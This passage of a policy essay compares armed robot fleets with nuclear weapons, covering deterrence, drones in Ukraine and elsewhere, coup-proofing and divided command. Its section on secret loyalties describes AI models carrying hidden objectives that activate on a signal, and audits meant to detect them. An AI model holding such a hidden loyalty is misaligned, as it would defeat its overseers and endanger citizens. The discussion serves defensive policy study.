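| Imprecise choice of targets | A blindfolded dictator with a revolver | Nuclear weapons |
| Precise choice of targets | Conventional weapons | Autonomous weapons |

Moore imagines a tyrant who orders everyone to do a daily headstand, and a Citizen K who refuses. If the tyrant has only warheads, punishing K means destroying everything within a mile. With a tank, the tyrant can threaten K and perhaps the neighbours, but needs many helpers to threaten the whole country, whereas autonomous weapons could go to every house.

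Moore also considers a crazier dictator, who destroys K's whole town so that nobody elsewhere dares to skip their headstands. Moore answers only that if warheads and robots are alike in this way, the world should regulate robots too, since it regulates warheads. A better answer is that the ruler would be destroying taxpayers and soldiers' families, and would soon need someone willing to launch the next warhead. Waltz made a similar point about civil wars and coups when he asked of factions with nuclear weapons, "Who would they aim at?" He thought soldiers who wanted power at home would rather have troops.

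The difference also matters abroad, because it is usually harder to make someone do something than to stop them from doing it. The economist Thomas Schelling called the first "compellence", to distinguish it from deterrence. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 200 threats that countries made between 1918 and 2001 to force another country to change its behavior. Threats by nuclear states worked about 20% of the time, and threats by other states about 32%.

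This low success rate does not prove that a bomb makes threats weaker, because nuclear states may demand more, and weaker countries may give way before anyone threatens them openly. Matthew Kroenig found that in crises between two nuclear powers, the one with more warheads was more likely to get its way. But Sechser and Fuhrmann argue convincingly that threats often fail because a warhead cannot seize disputed territory, and using one would bring such condemnation and danger that few targets believe the threat. Waltz thought nuclear blackmail worked only in special cases, such as when a country had already lost many soldiers in a war. In January 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, seemed to threaten massive retaliation for even minor provocations. That spring, communist forces in Vietnam still besieged and captured the French base at Dien Bien Phu.

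Unlike nuclear weapons, robots can be used in steps small enough to make a threat believable, and they can seize what their commander demands. A commander could send ten of them to occupy a customs post, then a hundred to take the port, and stop whenever the other side gave in. Robots are therefore closer to the weapons that Waltz thought dangerous to spread.

### Fleets that have to fight each other

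Waltz borrowed the strategist Bernard Brodie's point that missiles do not have to fight other missiles. HMS Dreadnought made older battleships obsolete in 1906 because it could sink them from further away, but a better Russian missile does not make an American missile useless, because both sides can still destroy cities. Robots do have to fight other robots, and a fleet with slower reactions or poorer aim might lose most battles against a fleet of the same size. A new software version could therefore upset the balance between two countries much faster than a new battleship did.

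Striking first also helps more with robot fleets than with nuclear weapons. A country that loses 90% of its 1,000 warheads in a surprise attack can still destroy 100 cities, so the attacker has gained nothing worth having. In 1962 the US Tactical Air Command promised that it could destroy 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba but would not guarantee all of them. Waltz used this example to explain why people who plan such attacks are deterred from launching them.

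Suppose two countries have 10,000 identical robots each. In a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War, each side loses machines at a rate proportional to the number of enemy machines still fighting. If a side with *A* machines fights to the end against a smaller side with *B*, it has √(*A*² − *B*²) left. Equal fleets wipe each other out. But if one side first uses a cyberattack to disable 30% of the other's robots, it fights 7,000 robots with 10,000 and finishes with about 7,100. The other side would have won with the same attack, so each has reason to strike first. In 1981 Waltz described this danger for any two forces that are both vulnerable to surprise.

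The outcome is worse for the defender if the attacker takes over the robots instead of disabling them. The attacker would then have 13,000 robots against 7,000, and would finish the war with almost 11,000, more than it had at the start. By contrast, nobody can capture a missile in flight and send it back. Lanchester's model assumes open ground where every machine can fire at every other, so it exaggerates the advantage of numbers in a city, where walls block fire. It still illustrates why a fleet whose software an enemy could reach would be a poor deterrent. A country could protect its robots by giving groups of them separate software and keeping some disconnected, much as nuclear powers hide some of their warheads on submarines.

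Deterrence also requires the victim to know whom to punish, and retaliating against the wrong country could start another war. Waltz doubted that a state could be sure of staying anonymous after a nuclear attack. Staying anonymous might be easier with hijacked robots, since they could belong to a local hospital and run software signed with a key stolen from a Chinese manufacturer. Ukraine spent ten days unsure who had restricted its satellite connections.

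One difference from nuclear weapons favours spreading robots. Allies could become stronger by combining their robot fleets, as they can with armies, whereas Waltz argued that they gain little by combining nuclear missiles and that each fears the other's decisions could destroy it. Three countries with 5,000 robots each might stop a neighbour with 10,000 if they trusted one another enough to fight together, although aggressors could form alliances too.

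### Robots with civilian jobs

Governments can restrict warheads without making ordinary life much worse, since warheads have no everyday civilian use. Nuclear energy is a harder case because it supplies electricity, but power stations and weapons usually need different grades of uranium. In the uranium most power stations use, less than 5% of the atoms are of the readily fissile kind, while weapons usually need about 90%, so inspectors can let a country make reactor fuel and forbid weapons-grade uranium. No similar threshold separates civilian robots from military ones, since the same hands can lift a patient or hold a rifle. A treaty could still restrict features that few civilian jobs need, such as weapon mounts, armour and communications hardened against jamming.

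Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that arms agreements have tended to work when inspectors could tell the weapon from civilian technology and the weapon was not integrated into the economy. They think a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, would meet both conditions. General-purpose robots, however, would meet neither.

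The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but permitted the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Fujimoto and Benz, researchers at an American national laboratory, describe how inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Both researchers regard nuclear arms control as the best available model for military AI, but they admit that AI has nothing like the neutron detector, because no test can yet prove to every expert's satisfaction that a model won't do something harmful.

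A robot is partly a machine that inspectors could count and partly software that they could not easily judge. Even counting is difficult, since research firms disagree about how many humanoids makers ship, although the makers are not trying to hide their shipments. Inspectors could record the fingerprint of each approved software version and check that robots were running it. However, nuclear agreements also depend on how long it would take a country to break them. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. A government with a million permitted robots could change their software overnight, and would need more time only for weapons and repairs.

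Agreements on robots might therefore start more modestly, with the confidence-building measures that Fujimoto and Benz recommend, in which governments tell one another about their research and military plans without accepting any limits. These measures would not prevent a sudden change of software, but they might keep a government from mistaking a faulty update for an invasion. Formal limits have weakened even for nuclear warheads. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

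### A ruler's own people

Nuclear weapons have not stopped governments from oppressing people inside their own borders. If anything, they have discouraged outsiders from helping. When Hungarians rebelled in October 1956, Dulles assured the Soviet Union that the United States would not interfere with its efforts to suppress them. Waltz cites this as an example of the caution that keeps the peace between nuclear powers, but it also left the Hungarians without American help.

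Robots would make this a bigger problem. A dictator with nuclear weapons still needs human police, but a robot fleet might replace them. If every government had a fleet, each might deter the others from invading and be free to use its robots at home. Katzke and Futerman similarly warn that a superintelligence strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give whoever controlled it unprecedented power over their own country.

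In the pair-counting model, the danger arises when only one side of a pair has the weapon. If the pair is a government and its people, the result is bleak, because that imbalance remains when another country acquires a fleet.

### Nuclear comparisons in AI strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, applies both nuclear nonproliferation and nuclear deterrence to AI. It recommends keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists, as governments do with fissile material. It also expects great powers to hold one another back, because if one state tried to use AI to dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps by hacking it or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

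Critics at RAND and elsewhere objected that mutual assured destruction threatens to punish an attack after it has happened, whereas preventing AI dominance would require a state to attack first, on uncertain evidence of how far its rival had got. A few months before the strategy appeared, Katzke and Futerman had argued that a race to superintelligence could provoke such a strike and lead to a great-power war. They concluded that countries would do better to agree not to race. Waltz thought that an earlier preventive strike, Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, had backfired by making Arab governments more determined to get the bomb and more careful to hide their work.

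Threatening sabotage might work somewhat better against a robot build-up than against an AI project, because robot factories are large and visible from satellites, and a fleet grows over years. Katzke and Futerman note that if a military capability improves gradually, other states can keep up and nobody gains a decisive advantage. But bombing a factory that makes robots for hospitals would be hard to justify, and it would not affect the robots already built.

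Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the other half of the analogy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a policy of keeping AI scarce would be hard to enforce and would concentrate AI in a few firms, creating single points of failure. They prefer to make society more resilient. Their criticism applies strongly to household robots, because one maker's servers can already be a single point of failure, but much less to armed swarms, which few people have a legitimate reason to own.

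Fujimoto and Benz, following Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, list three ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, it is digital rather than physical, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Robots share the first and third features, but they are physical, and building them requires factories, motors and magnets. Governments could control those supply chains to slow the growth of robot fleets, as they have controlled uranium to slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

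### States, companies and citizens

The case for spreading control is strongest among states, though it is weaker than the nuclear comparison suggests. Countries with nuclear weapons could still use them to deter an invasion, unless robots became good enough to find and destroy the weapons before they could be used. For the roughly 184 countries without nuclear weapons, a fleet could make conquest harder, especially if most of the robots were suited to guarding territory rather than crossing a border. Waltz considered such defence better than deterrence, because an attacker can see that he cannot win.

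But Waltz did not think that more great powers made the world safer. He preferred two to several, because with several it becomes unclear who threatens whom and who should respond. In *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, Cimbala (2017) has the same worry about a world of regional nuclear rivalries. Several robot powers with shifting alliances, fast-changing technology and a reason to strike first would look more like Europe in 1914 than like the Cold War.

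The analogy gives very little support to dividing fleets among companies. Deterrence between states works because each has cities and people that it cannot bear to lose. A company has assets and customers. If another company misused its robots, it would more likely call the police or raise its prices than send its own fleet to fight. No nuclear power lets companies own warheads. In the United States, private contractors help design and build them, but the government keeps the finished weapons. Under the same arrangement for armed robots, the government would command them all, which is also the drawback of public ownership.

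The warning against giving everyone nuclear warheads also applies to armed robots if one citizen could direct a large swarm of them, because nobody could deter every angry or suicidal owner and a single attack might kill thousands. The warning does not extend to a robot that cleans the kitchen, and banning household robots would leave the government as the only party with a fleet.

Household robots would not deter a government unless their owners armed them, coordinated them and kept their maker from switching them off. The result would be a militia, with most of the dangers of any other armed group.

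## Armed drones in Ukraine and beyond

Ukraine has come closer than any other country to arming its citizens' robots. After Russia invaded in February 2022, soldiers and volunteers fitted explosives to racing drones, and hobbyists 3D-printed parts at home. Most of Ukraine's drones are now first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers into a target using video from an onboard camera. They cost a few hundred dollars each.

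### Many makers, one army

Ukraine made about 300,000 drones in 2023 and around 4.5 million in 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Consolidation and capital*. Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, puts the 2025 figure at 4 million. Ukraine expects to make more than seven million in 2026, according to Azernews' *Ukraine's defense industry nears production limits despite wartime expansion*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. A government at war has reasons to exaggerate these numbers, but even the lower 2025 figure is about 11,000 drones a day.

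About 1,500 Ukrainian firms make defence technology, and roughly a third of them develop unmanned systems, according to Centrum.cz's *Ukrajinské drony potápějí ruské lodě a NATO je chce*. But a handful of firms make 80% of the drones, an investor, Jan-Erik Saarinen, told the Kyiv Independent. One of them, TAF Industries, makes over 80,000 a month, enough in a year to equal about a fifth of the 2025 total.

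Many makers also depend on Chinese parts, though it is unclear how many. Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*, write that the share of drones relying on Chinese components had fallen to around 38% by 2025. But KSE Institute (2025) gives 38% as the share of manufacturers that get more than half their components from Ukraine or the West. If the two figures come from the same survey, dependence on China is probably higher than Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn report.

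Buying is more dispersed than production. The defence ministry, the National Guard, the security service and military intelligence have separate budgets, and brigade commanders can buy drones themselves. Charities such as Come Back Alive and the Serhiy Prytula Foundation collect donations and deliver drones straight to units. In the early years, a maker could start without a customer. Mint's *Ukraine bets a free market for weapons production can out-innovate Russia* describes how Andriy Bondarenko, a tech entrepreneur with no experience of weapons, built an explosive ground robot with a friend, using their own money. Two months after they started, their robots were attacking Russian trenches without a government contract or approval.

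Once a drone reaches the front, however, a military crew flies it under a military commander. The state also influences which units get more drones. Units earn points for killing Russian soldiers and destroying Russian equipment, which they can exchange for drones on a state-funded market. Officials confirm each hit through Delta, the army's shared battlefield map.

Private companies have recently begun to fire weapons. One of them, Carmine Sky, has put heavy machine guns on towers in several regions. The guns recognise and aim at incoming drones, and an employee who may be hundreds of kilometres away checks the sky and opens fire. Sixteen firms have permits to do this kind of work, according to haqqin.az, citing the German broadcaster DW. The defence ministry insists that it has not handed anything over to private hands, because the firms work inside the national air defence system. A company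 with automatic guns across a country would be alarming if it could choose its own targets, so it matters a great deal whether the state can revoke the permits and stop the guns from firing.

### How much the drones do alone

People still fly most Ukrainian drones, but software often takes over for the last few hundred metres, where jamming tends to break the radio link. A study by CSIS, a Washington think tank, found that this guidance raises the share of FPV drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. One company sells a guidance module for $50 to $100. In 2024 the armed forces bought only 10,000 drones with AI, out of about two million made that year. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, thinks drones with such features were still a small share of the millions in use by September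 2026, though she found no reliable count.

CSIS also concluded that no weapon on the Ukrainian battlefield could find, select and attack targets entirely by itself. McAuliffe disagrees, citing the V2U, a drone Russia began using in early 2025. Ukrainian analysts who examined wreckage found an Nvidia computer running AI software, and some later models had no communications equipment. The lack of this equipment is good evidence that nobody could call those drones back, but it is little help in judging how well they chose their targets. In July 2026 another Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators had picked the general area, and software picked the exact point to strike.

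In spring 2026 President Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had captured a Russian position without any infantry. People may still have steered them by remote control, as they did with the robots in a similar attack near Kharkiv in December 2024.

According to Zagorodnyuk, drone units make up about 20% of Ukraine's forces and cause over 80% of Russian casualties. This partly supports the fear that fewer people will be needed to do the killing, but a fifth of a large army is still many people who could refuse. Software that lets one crew direct several drones will reduce the number needed. The Ukrainian company Swarmer has a system in which one reconnaissance drone plans the route and two bomber drones coordinate which of them drops its bombs first. By September 2025, one unit had used it more than 100 times.

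### Whether making drones brought political power

Ukrainians who make or pay for drones have not gained much power over their government. Firms give up command of their drones on delivery, and donors cannot direct a brigade to use its drones against the government. Ukraine's hardest recent dispute over presidential power gives some evidence of this. In July 2025 Zelensky signed a law that put two anti-corruption agencies under the control of the prosecutor general. Crowds protested, the European Union objected, and nine days later parliament restored the agencies' independence, without drone makers having to threaten anyone.

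A private backer of armed men in Ukraine has already used them in a business dispute. In 2014 the billionaire Ihor Kolomoisky, then governor of Dnipropetrovsk, financed volunteer battalions that helped stop Russian-backed separatists. In March 2015 armed men occupied the offices of an oil company during his struggle with the state for control of it. President Petro Poroshenko dismissed him as governor within days, and the government brought the volunteer battalions under official command. Drone donors have money and public respect, but they don't control a comparable force.

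Control over supply seems to be moving towards the state. The defence ministry wants to reduce the number of competing models, which it calls the "drone zoo". In October 2026 it reported that its deliveries had grown almost 3.7-fold (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). Planned production for the year is only about 1.6 times the 2025 total, which suggests that the ministry is buying a larger share. That should make supply more orderly, but people in the industry complain that the big contracts go to friends of the government.

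Hundreds of firms make drones in Ukraine. Russia has bombed drone factories throughout the war without seriously reducing output, because there are so many workshops. The main political effect of this dispersed production has been to help keep Ukraine from falling under Moscow's rule. It has left the balance of power between Ukraine's government and its citizens roughly unchanged.

### Cartels, rebels and the Houthis

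Armed groups elsewhere have bought the same kinds of drones without government supervision. Mexico's defence ministry counted 5 attacks with bomb-dropping drones in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first seven and a half months of 2023. Cartels use the drones against one another, soldiers, and villagers they want to drive out. Colombia's authorities recorded more than 100 drone attacks in 2024, mostly by guerrillas and drug gangs. That July, a drone bomb killed a ten-year-old boy at a football pitch in the country's south-west.

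These numbers are tiny compared with those from Ukraine, whose forces hit at least 215,000 targets with drones in the summer of 2025 alone, according to KSE Institute. But a cartel can empty a village without thousands of attacks because the villagers have nothing to shoot back with.

Drones have also helped weak groups against governments, with mixed results. In May 2017 General Raymond Thomas, who commanded American special forces, said that Iraqi troops fighting the Islamic State in Mosul had faced about 70 drones in a single day. The group still lost the city. DJI, which made many of the drones, set its software to block flights over large parts of Iraq and Syria, but users could get around the block with altered software.

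Syrian rebels used drones, among other weapons, to overthrow Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, cites early reports that the army's lack of defences against drones contributed to its collapse. The rebels' victory removed a brutal dictator, but Syrians did not immediately get to vote on his replacement. Rebel commanders met in January 2025 and made their own leader president.

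The Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, have gone furthest in turning cheap weapons into income. In March 2025 the US Defense Department said they had attacked American warships 174 times and commercial ships 145 times since 2023, with missiles as well as drones. Davis puts the price of a Houthi drone at $2,000 to $20,000 and cites a United Nations estimate that shipping companies pay the group $180 million a month for protection. The United States spent $5 billion in a year responding to the attacks without noticeably reducing the cost to world shipping. Collecting money under threat is a step from blocking traffic towards governing it, though the Houthis cannot give orders to anyone on board.

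Cheap drones make it easier to resist a strong government and easier to terrorise a weak community, and the same group can do both. People who already have an armed organisation are best able to benefit. A single villager with a drone can kill a gunman, but he still needs neighbours to keep watch, a supply of drones and some agreement about when to use them.

### Why acting together matters so much

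The model by Frederick Lanchester mentioned earlier shows how much that agreement is worth. Suppose *A* robots fight *B* robots, and each robot can aim at any enemy. If each of the *A* robots destroys enemies at rate *a*, and each of the *B* robots at rate *b*, losses follow two equations:

d*A*/d*t* = −*bB* and d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Multiplying the first equation by 2*aA* and the second by 2*bB* shows that *aA*² and *bB*² fall at the same rate, so *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant. This result, Lanchester's square law, means that a fleet's strength is proportional to the quality of its robots and to the square of their number. A side with half as many robots needs robots four times as good to fight evenly.

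Imagine a ruler with 50,000 robots who faces ten rivals with 10,000 equally good robots each, twice as many in total. If the ruler fights them one at a time, the first battle destroys one rival's 10,000 robots and leaves the ruler with √(50,000² − 10,000²), or about 49,000. After all ten battles, the ruler has about 38,700 left and the rivals have none. If the ten rivals fight together, they win with √(100,000² − 50,000²), or about 86,600 robots left.

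The ruler could defeat all ten separately with slightly under 32,000 robots, less than a third of their combined total. In this model, distributing robots protects people only if they can act together.

The rivals may find it hard to act together. If one stays out, the other nine still win, losing about 1,700 robots each instead of 1,300, so each rival has a reason to let the others do the fighting. If five stay out, the remaining five only fight the ruler to a draw. The ruler can also offer some of them a separate peace. Something like this happened in Myanmar. In October 2023, three ethnic armies attacked the military government together, dropping bombs from commercial drones, and captured a string of towns and bases. The government then acquired more drones of its own, and China, which wanted quiet on its border, put pressure on the rebels. By the end of 2025, two of the three armies had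 agreed to separate ceasefires, and one of them had given back the city of Lashio.

### How drone warfare differs from the model

Lanchester's square law assumes open ground, continuous losses, and no retreats or reinforcements. If robots fire blindly into an area, or meet in narrow streets where only a few can fight at once, his linear law fits better. Under that law *aA* − *bB* stays constant, and splitting a force does not weaken it. Each of the defender's robots may also be more effective than each of the attacker's, for example because they are already hidden and do not have to move.

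| Assumption | The ten rivals fight one at a time | The ten fight together |
|---|---|---|
| Square law, equal robots | The ruler wins with 38,700 left | The rivals win with 86,600 left |
| Square law, each rival robot 2.5 times as effective | Both sides run out in the tenth battle | The rivals win with about 94,900 left |
| Linear law, equal robots | The ruler runs out in the fifth battle, and the other five fleets are untouched | The rivals win with 50,000 left |

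An alliance is therefore most valuable in open fighting between similar machines. A large advantage for defenders could partly make up for lacking an alliance.

FPV drones do not fit either law very well because most of them explode when they hit something, so a ruler would not have 38,700 left for the next battle. If Ukraine used drones as fast as it plans to make them in 2026, a stock of 50,000 would last less than three days, so factories and supplies of parts matter more than the fleet's initial size. Software also matters. If a guidance module raises the hit rate from 15% to 75%, each drone becomes five times as effective, and by the square law 10,000 drones with the module could match about 22,000 without it.

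Davis prefers a model that the American naval officer Wayne Hughes designed for ships with missiles. In each round, a side with *B* units loses (*αA* − *yB*)/*z* of them to *A* attackers, where *α* is the number of well-aimed missiles each attacker fires, *y* the number each defender can shoot down, and *z* the number of hits needed to knock out one unit. Hughes summed up his advice as "Fire effectively first". Suppose six drone crews face ten, each crew can launch four drones and shoot down one, and one hit knocks out a crew. If the six crews attack first, they launch 24 drones, the defenders shoot down ten, and the remaining 14 may knock out all ten enemy crews. The larger side would win just as completely by attacking first.

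Ten allies who gather all their machines in one place give the enemy one excellent target. Davis argues that on a battlefield full of cheap drones, an army needs to concentrate to take ground but will be destroyed if it stays concentrated. It has to spread out, come together briefly once it has blinded the enemy, and spread out again. Allies would therefore do best to keep their fleets apart and attack at the same time, which takes even more trust and better communications than fighting side by side.

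### Whether drones favour the defender

If drones mainly help defenders, small fleets could protect their owners without much cooperation. Zagorodnyuk thinks they do for now. Attackers have to move, drones spot them quickly, and a large group draws fire before it reaches the enemy. Russia has mostly stopped attacking in large formations and sends a few soldiers forward at a time. KSE Institute finds that attack drones are improving faster than defences against them, which seems to contradict Zagorodnyuk. They can both be right, because a drone can be very hard to shoot down and still be used mostly to stop people from advancing.

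The balance may be changing. Horowitz and colleagues credit drones with much of Ukraine's success in retaking 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, partly because the drones struck supplies and radar far behind the front. But SpaceX blocked Russia's unapproved Starlink terminals that month, so it is hard to know how much of the success was due to drones. Defences are also getting cheaper. Just Security compares a $2,500 Ukrainian interceptor drone with a Patriot missile, which can do the same job but costs over $3 million.

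Davis thinks the argument misses the point, because defenders also have to gather troops to hold a position, which makes them targets for drones. Noah Smith describes the result in an essay that DeLong reprints in *All Non-Drone Militaries Are Obsolete*. Ukraine still needs people to hold territory, but they hide alone or in tiny groups in dugouts, sometimes for months, because a drone will probably kill them if they come out. Smith expects ground robots to take over more of this work. *Ghost in the Machine*, a historical essay on unmanned war, argues that wars for survival will still demand large numbers of soldiers, whatever leaders hoped in peacetime.

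Inside a country, an advantage for defenders would not necessarily protect the public. Someone who seized the parliament and television stations would then have that advantage, because loyal troops would have to cross open streets to retake them. The advantage would help a town that armed itself with drones in advance, but a cartel could just as easily control such a town.

Governing territory also takes more than holding it. Today's drones can make a road too dangerous to use, but a ruler would still need people, or robots with good hands, to search a flat or take someone to prison.

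## Dividing command inside one state

Police search flats and take people to prison, and most democracies already divide control of this work. A minister sets the budget, a police chief gives the orders and a judge signs the warrant. A state that gave such work to robots could own the whole fleet and still divide command of it, so that no one person could turn all of it on the public. Rulers have long divided their human forces too, though mostly to protect themselves.

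### Rival forces and coups

*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) provides some of the best evidence on whether counterbalancing an army with other forces prevents coups. Erica De Bruin, an American political scientist, recorded which countries had presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's control, and combined these data with 16 case studies. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed in countries with such forces. Her evidence mostly supported the explanation that rival forces give some soldiers a reason to resist, rather than that they make a plot harder to coordinate. The officers of a presidential guard, for example, may lose their jobs or their lives if the army takes over.

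Because robots have no jobs to lose, separate fleets would discourage a coup only if their commanders expected to suffer from it and could use their robots to oppose it.

Counterbalancing can also provoke new coup attempts by causing resentment in the regular army, as De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020). In Ghana, the officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah in 1966 complained that his guard regiment got better treatment than the army. An earlier paper by De Bruin found that counterbalancing frequently provoked coups, according to Hamilton College, where she teaches. A reviewer of her book for PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was also unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups. Powell concluded in a doctoral dissertation that coup-proofing does prevent coups, but he studied a wider set of ways to weaken an army.

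These findings can be consistent with each other. About half of all coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded. Suppose a country has a 4% chance of an attempt each year, and so a 2% chance of a successful coup. If a new guard force raises the chance of an attempt to 6% but lets only 30% of attempts succeed, the yearly risk of a successful coup falls only to 1.8%, and the country has 50% more attempts.

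De Bruin also warns that a failed coup can become a civil war, because each side has an armed force that expects to suffer if it loses. In Sudan, President Omar al-Bashir built up a militia called the Rapid Support Forces, partly to protect himself from his own army. In 2019 the militia joined the army in removing him, and in 2023 the two went to war with each other.

Dividing an existing army is dangerous because it may retaliate. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) argues that dictators who succeed in doing so time it carefully. A robot fleet would be easier to divide before it was built, because no commander would have to give anything up.

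Most of this evidence is about protecting rulers from their soldiers. A presidential guard does nothing to stop a self-coup, in which someone already in office seizes unlawful power, as Yoon was accused of attempting in Seoul. To protect the public from a president, at least one force must answer to someone the president cannot dismiss. Small examples in the United States are the police force of about 2,000 officers that answers to Congress and the National Guard, which state governors command until the president calls it into federal service.

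### Two keys and a code

Governments have divided control of nuclear weapons more carefully than control of any other weapon. American missile officers work in pairs and must turn their keys together, with the switches too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another bunker must do the same. Many weapons also have coded locks, called permissive action links, which the United States began fitting to weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. The crew cannot arm such a weapon until someone higher up sends the code, and some versions disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses.

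These measures make it hard for one angry or unstable officer to start a war, but crews may work around a lock they think will slow them down, as the officers in Montana did when they rigged their missiles in 1962. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, said that for years the Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros, which the Air Force denied. British submarine crews can launch without a code from London, because they might need to retaliate after London has been destroyed.

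None of this prevents a bad order from the top. The American president alone can order a nuclear attack, and the crews check only that the order is authentic. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off missile duty and later discharged him. Similar locks on robots would stop a rogue sergeant, but stopping a president would require a second key held by someone outside the president's chain of command.

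Each extra approval required makes abuse harder but also makes lawful orders more likely to arrive late. Suppose each key-holder, independently of the others, has a 5% chance of being someone who would approve an unlawful order and a 10% chance of being unreachable when a lawful one comes.

| Approvals needed | Chance that enough key-holders would approve an unlawful order | Chance that a lawful order is held up |
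|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three approvals out of five is better by both measures than relying on one person or a pair, but it is vulnerable if the key-holders are not independent. If there is a 2% chance that a president replaces all five with loyalists, the risk of abuse rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%. Who appoints the key-holders therefore matters more than whether there are five or seven.

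### Forethought's rules for military robots

Forethought also proposes ways to prevent coups that rely on AI. Its main rule for military robots is that no single person should control enough of them to stage a coup.

It suggests two arrangements. Junior officers could each command a small group of machines, so that a general would have to give orders through them, as generals do now. Or a large group of machines could act together, but only after several people had approved the order. A bigger change of objectives would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto an unlawful order. The first arrangement keeps officers who could act as Colonel Cho did when he told the reinforcements in Seoul not to cross the bridge. But it needs many officers, since 100,000 robots in groups of 50 would take 2,000. Armies that buy robots to save on personnel will probably prefer the second arrangement.

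The robots would be trained to obey the law and refuse orders to break it. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on the country's own citizens. They could fight abroad, or against invaders and hostile AI systems at home, but only human soldiers could put down a human rebellion. This rule is easier for a machine to apply than the whole of the law, but it alone would not stop a robot from carrying a legislator out of the chamber without firing.

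The rules depend on what machines could do, whatever their owners bought them for. Forethought wants similar safeguards on any fleet of general-purpose robots that someone could quickly turn into a military force, and close supervision of any automated factory that could secretly switch to making weapons. Both proposals would cover a company in Tesla's position if it succeeds in building a million robots a year.

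#### Finding a secret loyalty

A robot with a secret loyalty would obey its commanders and the law until the person it secretly served gave a signal. Forethought wants armies to buy from several suppliers, so that one disloyal maker could not corrupt enough machines for a coup. The suppliers would also have to use AI from different developers, because a loyalty hidden in one developer's model could pass to every robot built with it. In case this fails, each weapon would have a human-controlled off-switch that does not depend on what its AI has learned.

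Ordinary testing may not reveal a secret loyalty, because whoever planted it would have trained the model to pass the tests. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked teams of researchers to find it. According to Forethought, the teams that could search the training data succeeded, and a team that could only question the model failed. Forethought therefore wants independent auditors to see the training data, the model's internals and the history of every change to the code.

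It would also make a secret loyalty harder to plant. Different teams would write the rules for the model's behaviour, turn them into training data and train the model, and several people would review all the code. After training, the developer would store the model's digital fingerprint in several safe places so that any later change could be detected. Testers would then try to plant a loyalty themselves to see whether these defences worked.

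A matching fingerprint proves only that the model is the one the auditors examined. If they missed something, every robot will have it. Forethought admits that detection could be very difficult if a developer's technology is far ahead of its auditors'.

#### Sharing information and capabilities

Forethought's plan would add other checks to auditing. Developers would tell employees, officials and legislators from all the major parties what their AI can do and who is using it. AI systems would alert outsiders if someone asked for help with a coup, and the law would protect human whistleblowers.

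How widely an AI capability was shared would depend on the danger it posed. Several government bodies would supervise military AI, but few people would have it. People who protect critical systems would get AI hacking tools first. AI that is good at strategy would normally go to the public, or at least to all political parties, so that a president did not have a far better adviser than the opposition.

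Forethought would also divide decisions about building and using AI. It proposes that companies have strong independent boards, and that their contracts with the government let each side veto especially dangerous uses. Its model for dividing decisions between countries is the Quebec Agreement, under which the United States, Britain and Canada set up a joint committee on nuclear weapons during the Second World War.

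Some Americans want the government to merge the leading AI companies' work into one national project. Forethought accepts that this could reduce reckless racing and make theft harder, but recommends avoiding it unless other dangers require it, because outsiders would know too little to audit the project properly and every ministry would depend on one supplier. If a government went ahead, Forethought recommends that several companies adapt and sell the resulting AI, and that courts, legislators and ideally allied countries supervise the project. The legislature might also have to approve the hiring and firing of the project's leaders.

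### One unlawful order

A hypothetical country has 30,000 police robots and has adopted most of these ideas. Three companies each supplied 10,000 robots, and the AI comes from three developers. No officer commands more than 200 robots. An operation with more than 500 robots needs approval from three of five people: the interior minister, the police chief, the capital's mayor, a judge on duty and an official chosen by parliament. The robots accept new software only if the maker, an independent agency and parliament's auditor have all signed it. Parliament and the constitutional court each immediately receive their own copy of every order.

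The president has lost an election, and parliament is about to confirm the result. He cites a bomb threat, though there is no bomb, and wants 2,000 robots to clear the building and let nobody back in.

1. The president calls the interior minister. An honest minister might refuse, but the president appointed a loyal one last week.
2. The minister asks for approvals. The mayor and parliament's official say no. The police chief and the judge have ten minutes to decide and believe in the bomb, so the order has its three approvals.
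3. If they had refused as well, the minister could have sent ten officers separate orders for 200 robots each. Every order would have been under the limit, so the system has to add up orders for the same place to catch the trick.
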